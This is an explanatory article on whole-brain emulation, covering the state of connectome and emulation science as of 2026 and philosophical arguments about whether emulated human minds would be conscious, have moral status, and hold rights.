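# The moral status and legal rights of emulated human minds

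## What is a whole-brain emulation?

A whole-brain emulation is a running computer model of one particular brain, faithful enough to reproduce the thought and behaviour of the person it came from. Some authors call it an "upload" or an "em". The human being whose brain supplied the data is called the biological original. Nobody has made a human emulation, so the debate about how such minds should live, work and own things is still hypothetical. A standard early reference is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole brain emulation* (2008), a roadmap linked to a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extrapolating existing technology could be enough to build one. They also considered the economic effects of copyable brains and the prospect of people keeping backups of themselves.

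### From a brain to a running model

Emulating a brain ideally starts while the brain is still alive. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how researchers record neurons as they fire, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up under a microscope. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one drives another or how readily each one fires. Modellers use the recordings to set those values and, later, to check whether the model behaves as the brain did.

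The next step requires a dead brain, which technicians preserve with aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place, or by cooling it with additives that limit ice growth. All electrical activity stops, but there is some reason to think that much of the person could survive this. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain is electrically silent, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality afterwards. Long-term memory therefore seems to be stored in the brain's structure, which good preservation would keep. Short-term memory more likely depends on ongoing activity, so an emulation might well have no memory of the last moments before preservation.

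Technicians then cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

Modellers turn the map into a program. In a simple version, each neuron is a unit that keeps a slowly decaying total of its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed versions track the flow of ions through the cell membrane, or let synapses strengthen with use so that the model can learn. Finally, modellers give the model a virtual or robotic body. Simulated senses feed signals to the model, its outputs move the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up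 next.

This route destroys the brain, so the biological original is dead before the emulation runs. A non-destructive scan would leave the person alive and unharmed. The original and the emulation would then both exist, which would make it more pressing to ask whether they are the same person. No current method comes close to such a scan. Scanners outside the skull, such as fMRI and EEG, cannot distinguish single neurons, and the probes that surgeons insert during operations record perhaps a hundred of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time.

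### Emulations, imitations and other AI

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation by how a model produces its behavior. An emulation produces the right outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics as the brain, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation can produce them by any means. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than its author's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not. The diary model is a record-based simulation, which is an imitation of a person built from writings, recordings and other data without a brain scan.

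A general-purpose chatbot is even less like a whole-brain emulation. It learned from text written by many people and does not copy any particular person, so it has no biological original, no earlier life and no estate that could be disputed.

The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" leaves open what an emulation must reproduce. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, describes a disagreement about this. Some people think it would be enough to reproduce the input-output relations of the brain's relevant components. Others think the parts of the machine must themselves interact as the parts of a brain do, which might require special brain-like hardware. The dispute matters most for whether an emulation would be conscious.

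Because an emulated mind is a stored state plus a computer that runs it, its operators can do things with it that nobody can do with a human brain. Most of the later argument depends on four of these abilities.

- Copying: an operator starts a second running instance from an emulation's stored state. One accountant at nine o'clock is two accountants a minute later, and from then on each has her own day.
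- Backup: an operator keeps a stored state that is not running. If a fire destroys the computer on Friday and the last backup dates from Monday, the emulation restarts with four days missing.
- Variable speed: faster hardware gives an emulation more subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it. At a hundred times human speed, a lawyer could put a year's work into a case between Monday morning and Thursday night.
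- Editing: every connection is data, and an operator who understood the data could change it. A soldier might lose his memory of an ambush, or his reluctance to obey orders.

### Moral status and legal personhood

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and legal personhood if the law treats it as able to hold rights and duties. The two are easy to confuse because adult humans have both.

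Moral status is distinct from legal personhood. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue, but hardly anyone thinks that dissolving it wrongs the company itself, as distinct from its staff, creditors and shareholders. Most people accept that torturing a dog wrongs the dog, and many legal systems punish the torturer, but those systems usually class the dog as property, and it cannot own or inherit anything. An argument that emulations matter morally would therefore not by itself make them legal persons, and a statute that made them legal persons would not settle whether they matter morally.

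### The science in late 2026

Progress depends heavily on the size of the brain. The table follows the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a 1 mm worm) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Simulated worm that senses and crawls |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole-brain model that predicts parts of feeding and grooming |
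| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale networks with inferred wiring |

Emulating a brain can remain difficult even after its wiring has been mapped. Researchers published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but forty years later no one has faithfully emulated its 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues that revealed one reason. The experimenters activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses. Modellers usually lack the data to account for these signals, because no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's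 neurons at once with enough precision to detect single spikes.

Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring of over 127,000 fly neurons, using very simple model cells and a single adjustable number for the strength of all synapses. Of its 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. That is high accuracy for a model based on wiring and one free parameter, though these circuits were already well understood.

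Eon Systems, a start-up, gave this model a simulated body in early 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* relayed the company's initial claim to have connected a complete fly brain emulation to that body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. A virtual fly followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walked on and ate. Every 15 milliseconds the program passed sensory signals to the brain model and the activity of a few output neurons back to the body.

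The brain model did not work the legs. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the walking, and a handful of neurons steered them, where a real fly has over a thousand neurons running from brain to body. The team chose by hand how much a given neuron's firing should turn or speed up the fly. It described the visual input as somewhat "decorative", since vision barely affected behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones. The demonstration therefore showed that a model built from a connectome can sit in a loop with a body and set off recognisable behaviours. It did not show that wiring alone yields a fly's full behaviour, as Eon Systems itself wrote, and it reproduced instincts that flies share, with no test of anything that one fly had learned. For a human emulation, what the individual has learned is most of the point. (Philip Shiu, who led the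 2024 model, worked on Eon's fly and is also a co-author of the 2025 survey.)

Better data has since become available. Earlier maps left out how the brain connects with the rest of the body. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June and covered in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, addresses this gap. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the first complete map of an adult male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. A preliminary dataset described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* may be more useful for emulation, because it combines brain activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Modellers need such paired data to learn how structure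 produces function.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and that the whole job would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which reports those figures, estimates that the job would now cost about $100 million and take about five years. Most of the saving has to come from proofreading. A swelling gel enlarges the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels give neurons distinct colours, and a Google tool called PATHFINDER proofreads about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a mouse brain of about 450 cubic millimetres would still need around 6.7 million hours, so the new estimate holds only if those hours are cheap or the rate keeps rising. The main demonstration of the protein labels covered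 about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. The new estimate is projected from promising methods that nobody has yet combined at scale.

A human brain is some 3,000 times larger than a mouse's, and images of it at 10-nanometre resolution would fill over two zettabytes (two billion terabytes). Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since a team at Fudan University in China has already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show cells, so the network was the size of a human brain but did not model any particular person's brain.

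### What experts expect

An essay from Asimov Press describes it as plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, only about 8% of those invited, in which the median respondent expected a longer wait. That respondent predicted the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. The median estimate of the probability that a well-preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had also made recordings from that animal while it was alive. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from such a brain, answers clustered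 around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% seems to reflect a split in opinion more than a widely held view.

The same three researchers then surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). They asked the physicians to imagine an elderly patient, preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, whose brain proves intact down to the synapses. The physicians estimated the probability that a significant amount of the information behind the patient's long-term memory and personality remained, so that revival might be technologically possible, "even in the distant future". The median estimate was 25.5%. On a looser question, whether preservation could plausibly allow some form of revival, 27.9% called it somewhat or very plausible and 47.0% somewhat or very implausible.

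The 25.5% figure reflects physicians' views on whether revival might be possible after excellent preservation, not the chance that anyone will ever revive a preserved patient. In practice, preservation begins only after a declaration of death, and the delay can do serious damage. The survey question also did not mention emulation, so respondents may have had biological repair in mind. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, which might reflect better information or prior enthusiasm. The researchers have commitments of their own, since Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on how and why to abolish death. Most physicians have no special knowledge of how brains store memories, so their answers are better evidence of how doctors might respond to a patient's request for preservation than of whether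 it would work.

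## Would an emulated human mind have moral status?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe two capacities that philosophers often treat as grounds for moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of abilities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. On a common view, a mouse has some moral status because it is sentient, and a human adult has more because they are also sapient.

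An emulation would plan, argue and describe itself much as its biological original did. It is much less clear whether the emulation would feel anything, and most of the disagreement about its moral status starts with that question.

### The argument in premises

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that one being deserves more moral consideration than another only if some relevant difference between them justifies it. They add that some possible AIs, which reason as humans do and can feel joy and suffering, do not differ from humans in any such respect. They conclude that these AIs would deserve about as much consideration as humans do. On this view, anyone who ranks such an AI below a human has to name the difference that justifies the ranking. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this challenge the Difference Test.

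The conclusion is deliberately limited to possible AIs and does not pick out any kind of machine. Schwitzgebel and Garza treat the argument as a template for others to fill in by specifying what counts as a relevant difference and which artificial beings have none. Emulations fit the template unusually well because their makers would be trying to reproduce the psychology of an actual human.

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status. Psychological properties include what a mind can do and what it feels. Social properties include relationships such as parenthood and citizenship. A being's body and architecture matter only through their effects on these properties. One reason they give is that the well-known modern secular theories already work this way. Kantians, for example, look to rational capacities, and utilitarians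 look to pleasure and pain. They also appeal to science fiction, whose readers tend to judge robots and simulated people by how they think, feel and behave. This second reason is weaker, because a novelist can stipulate that a robot suffers, whereas it is uncertain whether a real emulation would suffer.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend two principles about moral status. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. They compare rejecting this principle to racism, because they think substrate matters no more in itself than skin colour. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, two beings that differ only in how they came to exist also have the same moral status. Hardly anyone now thinks that caste or in vitro fertilisation affects a child's status, and even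 opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other. A being's origin can still matter indirectly. If a procedure at conception caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's status would differ, but only because the child had no mind. Bostrom had already defended the point about origins in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*.

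Applied to an emulation, the whole argument runs like this:

1. Two beings differ in moral status only if some relevant difference between them justifies it.
2. The material a mind runs on and the way it came to exist are not relevant in themselves.
3. An emulation would function as its biological original did.
4. It would have conscious experience like the original's.
5. It would not differ from the original in any other relevant way.
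6. So it would have the same moral status as the original.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few people want to say that status can differ for no reason. Some religious thinkers might say that God gives humans a higher status than their artificial equivalents, which treats origin as relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that a god who ranked psychologically and socially identical beings unequally would be morally deficient. They answer the objection that machines lack souls by following Alan Turing, arguing that whatever gives humans souls, whether a natural process or God, might do the same for a machine.

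The philosopher John Searle and others who think consciousness depends on biology deny that a computer emulation would be conscious. They can consistently accept both non-discrimination principles, because the principles cover only beings that have the same experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that substrate non-discrimination does not imply that a computer could be conscious. Jaeger, in Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), goes further than Searle and denies that anyone could separate a mind from its body, so he would also reject the claim that an emulation could function as its original did. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson leaves consciousness aside and suggests that it matters morally whether a mind can be copied.

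The claim about function leaves some room for error. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that an emulation would drift from its original over time, partly because of random noise in real neurons. That would be a serious problem for someone who hoped to survive as the emulation, but it matters much less for moral status. People's personalities can also change after a stroke or a religious conversion, and few people would say they count for less.

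### Replacing the brain piece by piece

No instrument can detect consciousness, so the main argument that an emulation would be conscious is a thought experiment. In a version from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which Shores recounts, a surgeon operates on a patient who is awake. A computer learns to mimic the top layer of her brain, then temporarily takes over from it. If she notices no change, the surgeon removes that layer and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty and the computer has replaced her whole brain.

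Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, turns this story into an argument. He assumes that a computer can reproduce the input and output of every neuron, and of any other part of the brain that matters. If some such part works in a way that no computer can calculate, the argument does not apply. If the assumption holds, each replacement part affects its neighbours exactly as the old part did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If she said she was conscious before the first replacement, she will still say so after the last. Chalmers then considers three possibilities for what happens to her experience along the way.

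- Her consciousness might vanish at a single step. Chalmers asks the reader to split that step into ten smaller ones and look again. Either her consciousness now fades across the ten, or it still vanishes at one of them, and then that one can be split too. Eventually either the loss is gradual or one neuron, or a fragment of one, makes the difference between full experience and none. Chalmers finds the latter extremely unlikely.
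- It might fade. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, or no longer hear anything, while she goes on praising the red of a tomato and humming along to the radio. She would be functioning perfectly and yet be massively wrong about her own experience.
- It might stay. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible outcome, and infers that even the complete replacement would be conscious.

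The argument depends mostly on the case against fading. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, and some patients with damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But those patients have an obvious breakdown in function, such as bumping into furniture. The half-replaced patient functions normally, so her mistake would be much stranger. Chalmers still accepts that the procedure could, as a logical possibility, turn everyone into a zombie, a being that behaves normally and experiences nothing.

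He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives whose brains are gradually being replaced with artificial parts and who behave as they always did, few will seriously believe that those friends and relatives feel nothing. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would be just as convinced if their friends and relatives had in fact stopped having conscious experiences.

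Schwitzgebel and Garza use the same procedure to argue directly for rights. They argue that replacing a damaged bit of someone's brain with an artificial part that does the same psychological job would not reduce her rights, as long as her relationships also stayed the same. After enough replacements, she would be wholly artificial and still have all her rights. This argument works only if every replacement preserves her psychology, including her conscious experience, so it depends on an argument like Chalmers's.

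An emulation made by slicing and scanning a dead brain would skip the intermediate stages of gradual replacement. Chalmers covers this case by concluding more generally that systems with the same pattern of causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever they run on. To show that they are conscious in the same way, and not just conscious, he needs a further argument, for which he refers to his earlier work. If his general conclusion is right, a machine's conscious states don't depend on whether it reached its organisation through many operations or a single scan.

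### Biological objections

Critics of emulation think a program could simulate every event in a brain and still feel nothing, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet.

For Searle, as Shores explains him, consciousness arises from interactions among neurons, roughly as a rock's solidity arises from interactions among its molecules. It is a feature of the physical system and could not continue apart from it. Searle is best known for arguing that manipulating formal symbols is not enough for understanding. But Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand English or Chinese, which on his view requires consciousness. His position therefore counts against the consciousness of an emulation that runs as software on an ordinary computer, but leaves open the possibility that an artificial brain with the right physical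 powers could be conscious.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson complains that Searle credits brains with special "biological causal powers" and expects everyone to accept this without being told what those powers are. One candidate is the constant exchange of information between electrical and chemical formats in real neurons. If consciousness depends on that exchange, copying which neurons fire and when would not be enough, and an emulation might have to work at a much finer scale or on special hardware. This proposal is more specific, but its defenders would still have to explain why that exchange produces experience when an equally complicated exchange in silicon does not.

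Jaeger makes the broader charge that believers in uploading commit an "abstraction fallacy", his name for what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called misplaced concreteness in 1925. On his account, a living brain is a continuous mix of electrical, chemical and mechanical events. Scientists describe it as a pattern of discrete, rule-governed steps because the pattern is useful, and the fallacy is to treat that pattern as the mind itself. Jaeger puts the probability that uploading will ever give anyone immortality at basically zero.

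Jaeger traces the replacement argument back to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Planks have definite shapes, separate cleanly and do one job each, so a new plank can do everything the old one did. Jaeger thinks this holds because a ship is a machine. If neurons are not separable parts in that sense, nobody could make the perfect replacements that Chalmers's argument needs. Chemical signalling outside synapses in C. elegans gives this worry some support.

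Functionalists, who think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what the parts are made of, have a reasonable answer to this. Chalmers never assumed that neurons were the right unit. If chemicals diffusing between cells matter, the emulation has to reproduce them too. Working at a finer scale makes the engineering harder, perhaps hopelessly hard, but it doesn't affect the principle unless part of the process can't be computed. A faithful human emulation would also be strong evidence against Jaeger's doubts about separable parts, because it would show that a model built from parts can do what the whole brain did.

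The same success would not answer Searle's objection, since he could expect the emulation to behave perfectly and feel nothing. Jaeger complains that no experiment could test the computational view of mind, even in principle. He has a point, but it applies equally to the view that consciousness requires biology. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson summarises a similar worry from a *Journal of Philosophy* article: if two creatures could behave identically while only one was conscious, nobody knows much about which things are conscious.

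Functionalists still have two arguments that do not depend on an experiment. One is that the explanatory gap is the same size on both sides. Nobody can explain how silicon could produce experience, Chalmers notes, but nobody can explain how neurons do it either, and nobody has found a principled difference that would favour neurons. The other is that simulations do reproduce some things. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is entirely a matter of organisation. Jaeger's "map" is only a map if consciousness is more like wetness than like computing, and his charge of fallacy assumes an answer to that question. (So would a functionalist who cited the simulated computer as proof.)

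In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) side with the functionalists and state that sufficiently faithful emulations would be conscious, though they describe all their propositions as very tentative. They think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it. A faithful emulation would talk about its experience for much the same internal reasons as the original person did. It would be odd if those reasons had much to do with experience in the human but nothing to do with it in the emulation. This argument and the replacement argument seem to make consciousness in a faithful emulation more likely than not. Neither is close to proof, and both apply only to a model that reproduces the brain's internal workings, so they give little reason to think that a program that merely imitates a person's conversation is conscious.

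### Minds that can be copied and rewound

Aaronson's objection to deleting emulations does not depend on what they feel. In his 2013 essay, he asks whether it would be acceptable to delete an emulated brain just because it lacked some physical feature of biological brains. He proposes a rule that no one should irreversibly destroy knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps their owner. The destruction is worse when what is lost is more valuable and harder to replace, so the rule condemns both murder and the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Aaronson writes that deleting an emulation is "at worst like property damage" if other copies exist, because someone can restore it, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder.

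Under Aaronson's 2013 rule, deleting an emulated nurse who has run for ten years without being copied or backed up would be murder, even though she is software, because it would destroy the only record of what she knows and remembers. If a technician backs her up on Tuesday night, deleting her on Wednesday morning would be at worst property damage, although nothing about her has changed and she may not know that the backup exists.

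Aaronson acknowledges the oddity in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a 2024 talk, where he asks how a printout in a closet on the other side of the world could affect whether an act is murder. He takes this to show that killing a human has a definite meaning because humans get only one chance. He also suggests training AIs to protect and defer to minds that no one can cleanly copy or back up, on the grounds that their wishes matter most.

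The uncopied nurse is a problem for this later proposal. She falls outside the specially protected group because someone could copy her. But nobody has, so if her computer were destroyed, she would be gone for good. Aaronson's reason for protecting humans therefore applies fully to her. A patient who dies because the pharmacy was closed loses no less than one whose disease had no cure. If having only one chance is what matters, the nurse should get the same protection as a human for as long as she remains the only copy.

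The 2013 rule also misses much of what people usually mean by moral status. Aaronson says that deleting the last copy is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of something irreplaceable. That is a reason to preserve the nurse for the sake of others, and it would be weaker if they found her less interesting. The rule also covers only destruction. Someone could torture a backed-up emulation for a week and then restore her from the file, and the only information lost would be her memory of the torture. Explaining why that is wrong requires asking whether she suffered, and Aaronson considered it an advantage of his rule that it avoided such questions.

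Aaronson's contrast also requires that human brains be impossible to copy. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and he speculates that such states might affect what a person does. Whether they do so in a way that matters depends on whether the brain has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a level of description that an observer could read without destroying the brain and then use to predict it very accurately. Aaronson says this is an open question. If brains have such a layer, humans are copyable too. If they don't, a scan would at best produce a rough likeness of the person, whose moral status would again depend on what its mind was like. The contrast holds only in this second case, and only if being copyable makes a mind matter less.

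Aaronson has also considered the stronger idea that consciousness requires a system to keep amplifying microscopic events into irreversible records. An ordinary program that anyone could rewind might then feel nothing. He offered this as speculation that would resolve several puzzles about copied minds, and said he had no convincing argument for it. In *Scott Aaronson on free will*, an online discussion of the 2013 essay, one participant doubted that such puzzles were evidence of anything, because a copyable mind would be puzzled by the same questions and would need answers that did not depend on its being uncopyable.

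Schwitzgebel and Garza treat copying as relevant to how bad a death is, and see no general reason to value artificial lives less. If one person splits into five almost identical people and one of them dies ten minutes later, that seems less tragic than the death of someone who never split. But copying and durability can also make a death worse. An eighty-year-old woman might have ten years left while her artificial twin could expect a thousand, so the twin's death is arguably the greater loss. This seems the better way to understand Aaronson's examples. A recent backup reduces what an emulation loses when someone deletes it, but doesn't change whether it matters morally while it is running.

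### Grounds other than consciousness

Even if the biological theorists are right and emulations feel nothing, philosophers disagree about whether emulations would then lack moral status. According to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books about which beings matter morally, many philosophers think some kind of consciousness is sufficient for moral status, others think it is necessary, and some think it is neither.

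Agency is the most obvious alternative basis for moral status. An emulated lawyer could keep promises, revise her plans in response to criticism and object to being switched off without any inner experience. If rational agency is enough, she has moral status, and the dispute about silicon is irrelevant. But it is hard to say why frustrating her plans would be wrong. With a human, part of the answer is usually that she would be disappointed or afraid. If the emulation felt nothing, the wrong would have to lie in overriding a rational agent's choices, and some people find it hard to see how that could wrong a being for whom nothing is pleasant or unpleasant.

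Relationships are another possible ground for moral status. Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who holds that certain psychological capacities are enough for status, but that a being with lesser capacities can gain status from its relationships with beings who have more. Pets and human babies are the standard cases. An emulation of doubtful consciousness might similarly gain some status because her husband and children still love her and treat her as part of the family. But two otherwise identical emulations could then differ in status because one has a family and the other has outlived everyone who knew her, even though the second probably needs protection more. Warren's view is more useful for adding protection than for denying it, since on her account an emulation with the right capacities would have status without any relationships.

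The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks a being's moral status depends partly on how close it came to having typical human faculties. On his view, a human with a severe cognitive disability has higher status than an animal with similar abilities because the process that produced her could easily have produced someone with typical faculties. He also thinks a baby has higher status because of what it can become. A damaged emulation could have higher status for similar reasons if a slightly better scan would have produced a normal mind. Kagan's reasoning might also extend to an emulation that felt nothing because it ran on the wrong hardware, but the case is weaker because it is less clear that a small change would have made the emulation conscious.

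Bostrom and Shulman mention Warren's and Kagan's views as possible exceptions to substrate non-discrimination, since two beings with the same functions and experience could differ in their relationships or in what they could easily have been. Both views could in principle favour humans over emulations, because humans have more human relatives and a more typical human origin. But neither gives much reason to deny full moral status to a conscious emulation with adult human abilities, because Warren and Kagan use these factors mainly to raise the status of beings whose own capacities would give them less.

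Finally, morality might depend on agreement. On a view that Schwitzgebel and Garza associate with Thomas Hobbes, strangers owe each other nothing until they have some kind of social contract, and the same might hold between humans and machines. An emulation could negotiate and keep its side of a bargain, so it would be a better candidate for a contract than an alligator. But this view protects only those who can offer or threaten something. An emulation whose owner controls its power supply can do very little of either, and most people would regard its helplessness as a reason to treat it better.

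### Acting without knowing

Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Bostrom, thinks researchers should agree on a policy before the philosophical question is resolved. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy. He suggested to Gizmodo that it might be best to assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental processes" as whatever it emulates. On that assumption, a researcher who would give a mouse pain relief before an operation would take equivalent care with an emulated mouse. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human.

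The case for caution is that if people wrongly decide emulations feel nothing, they could overwork them, experiment on them or delete them while believing they had done no harm. They would dismiss the emulations' protests as mere output. If a company ran a hundred thousand copies of one miserable worker, there would be a hundred thousand victims. Bostrom and Shulman add that all this could happen unseen, inside a privately owned computer.

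The opposite mistake also has costs. If emulations feel nothing, money and effort spent on their comfort would go to machines when humans need them. Jaeger makes this complaint about concern for AI welfare in general. The mistake could also be fatal to the person who makes it. Someone with a few good years left might have her brain scanned and destroyed because she expects to wake up inside a computer. If the emulation is not conscious, she has died early and nobody has woken up. Chalmers leans towards optimism about survival, but he says he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive upload. (His hesitation comes from doubts about personal identity, which would remain even if the emulation were conscious.)

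Sandberg's rule is therefore easier to defend for some decisions than for others. Avoiding needless pain in an emulation is easy, so even a small chance that the pain is real justifies the effort. But when lives are at stake on both sides, treating possible consciousness as certain can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose a rescuer at a fire can save either one human or a computer that holds the only copies of two emulations. If she treats the emulations as certainly conscious and counts every life equally, she saves the computer. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that both are conscious, and that they matter only if they are, saving the computer saves 0.2 lives in expectation, so she saves the human. The rule is a good default for how to treat emulations in a laboratory, but it is not a general method for weighing them against humans, and it does not decide which rights they should have.

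Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear, which would let researchers avoid some of these choices. Taken strictly, their advice would rule out the first human emulation, whose status would almost certainly be unclear, and perhaps the animal emulations before it. A failed attempt might be worse than a successful one. Sandberg warns that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch such an emulation off, and he is unsure whether researchers could store it and try to make a better version.

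## Which rights would common ethical theories give an emulation?

Even if a faithful emulation has the same moral status as a human adult, it is unclear what others owe her. Ethical theories disagree about why humans have rights, and some human rights have no obvious meaning for a mind that an operator can stop, copy and restart.

Nadia is a hypothetical emulation of a tax accountant. A firm runs her on its own computers for a project of 200 working days. Every evening it pauses her and restores her to the state she was in that morning, so she starts each day with no memory of the project's earlier days. Her work is saved in files. When the project ends, the firm deletes her. Her days are reasonably pleasant, and nobody has another copy of her.

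### Four accounts of why people have rights

Utilitarians judge acts by the well-being they produce and give equal weight to equal well-being, whoever has it. For them, rights are rules worth having because people's lives usually go better when others respect them. An emulation that can suffer should therefore get whatever protections do the most good overall. An hour of pain at a hundred times human speed would count as a hundred hours. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, though the ethical weight of several emulations of one brain is disputed enough to be the subject of *Replication Ethics* (2017). (The same arithmetic might give emulations a very large claim on the world's resources.)

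Utilitarianism's main weakness here is that it lets a benefit make up for a separate harm. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider a company that gives an emulation large amounts of pleasure to offset the harm it has done her. They quote Schwitzgebel's point that nobody can justify punching a colleague by having once supported her pay rise. They add that a generous gift to a stranger does nothing for the person the giver robbed. A utilitarian can reply that these examples only show why people need a firm rule against punching and stealing. This reply is fairly good for humans, because people who harm others and promise to make up for it usually misjudge the harm or break the promise. It is weaker for an emulation in a sealed computer, because the operator could perhaps measure both the harm and the compensation.

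Kantians ground rights in rational agency. Someone who can choose her own ends and act for reasons has a dignity that others must respect, and they may not use her merely as a means. Her rights therefore hold even when breaking them would do more good. An emulation with adult human abilities would have the same protection, so her employer must not force her to work or lie to her about her situation. Her agreement would not make everything permissible, because Kantians also believe people owe themselves respect. Bradley and Saad discuss an example from Schwitzgebel and Garza, a conscious probe designed to want to dive into the sun and to enjoy it. If the mission is trivial, the probe lacks self-respect, and its makers were wrong to create it that way.

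Kantians lack a clear way to decide whose will counts when someone can restore an earlier version of a person. Nadia may agree in the morning to lose the day's memories, then refuse in the evening because she has had an idea she wants to keep. Humans change their minds too, but their later decision normally replaces the earlier one, whereas the firm can bring back the Nadia who agreed.

Contractarians think rights are the terms that people would rationally accept. The futurist and philosopher Max More (2008) applies this idea to people revived from cryonic suspension or uploaded. He imagines a negotiation without domination or threats, in which everyone understands what makes someone a person. The parties would consider the uploaded person's interests along with those of anyone who had to look after her. They might, for instance, guarantee her safe storage without promising to run her forever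 at other people's expense. He prefers this method to natural rights, which he thinks are hard to defend to anyone who hasn't studied philosophy for years, and to utilitarianism, because he doubts that sentience is enough for rights.

More also claims that his method needs no metaphysical assumptions, which is doubtful. The parties have to know what makes someone a person, and they would disagree about whether someone restored from a backup is the same person who went to work that day. His results also depend mostly on his ban on domination. Without the ban, Nadia would have almost nothing to bargain with, and a real firm may see no reason to follow it.

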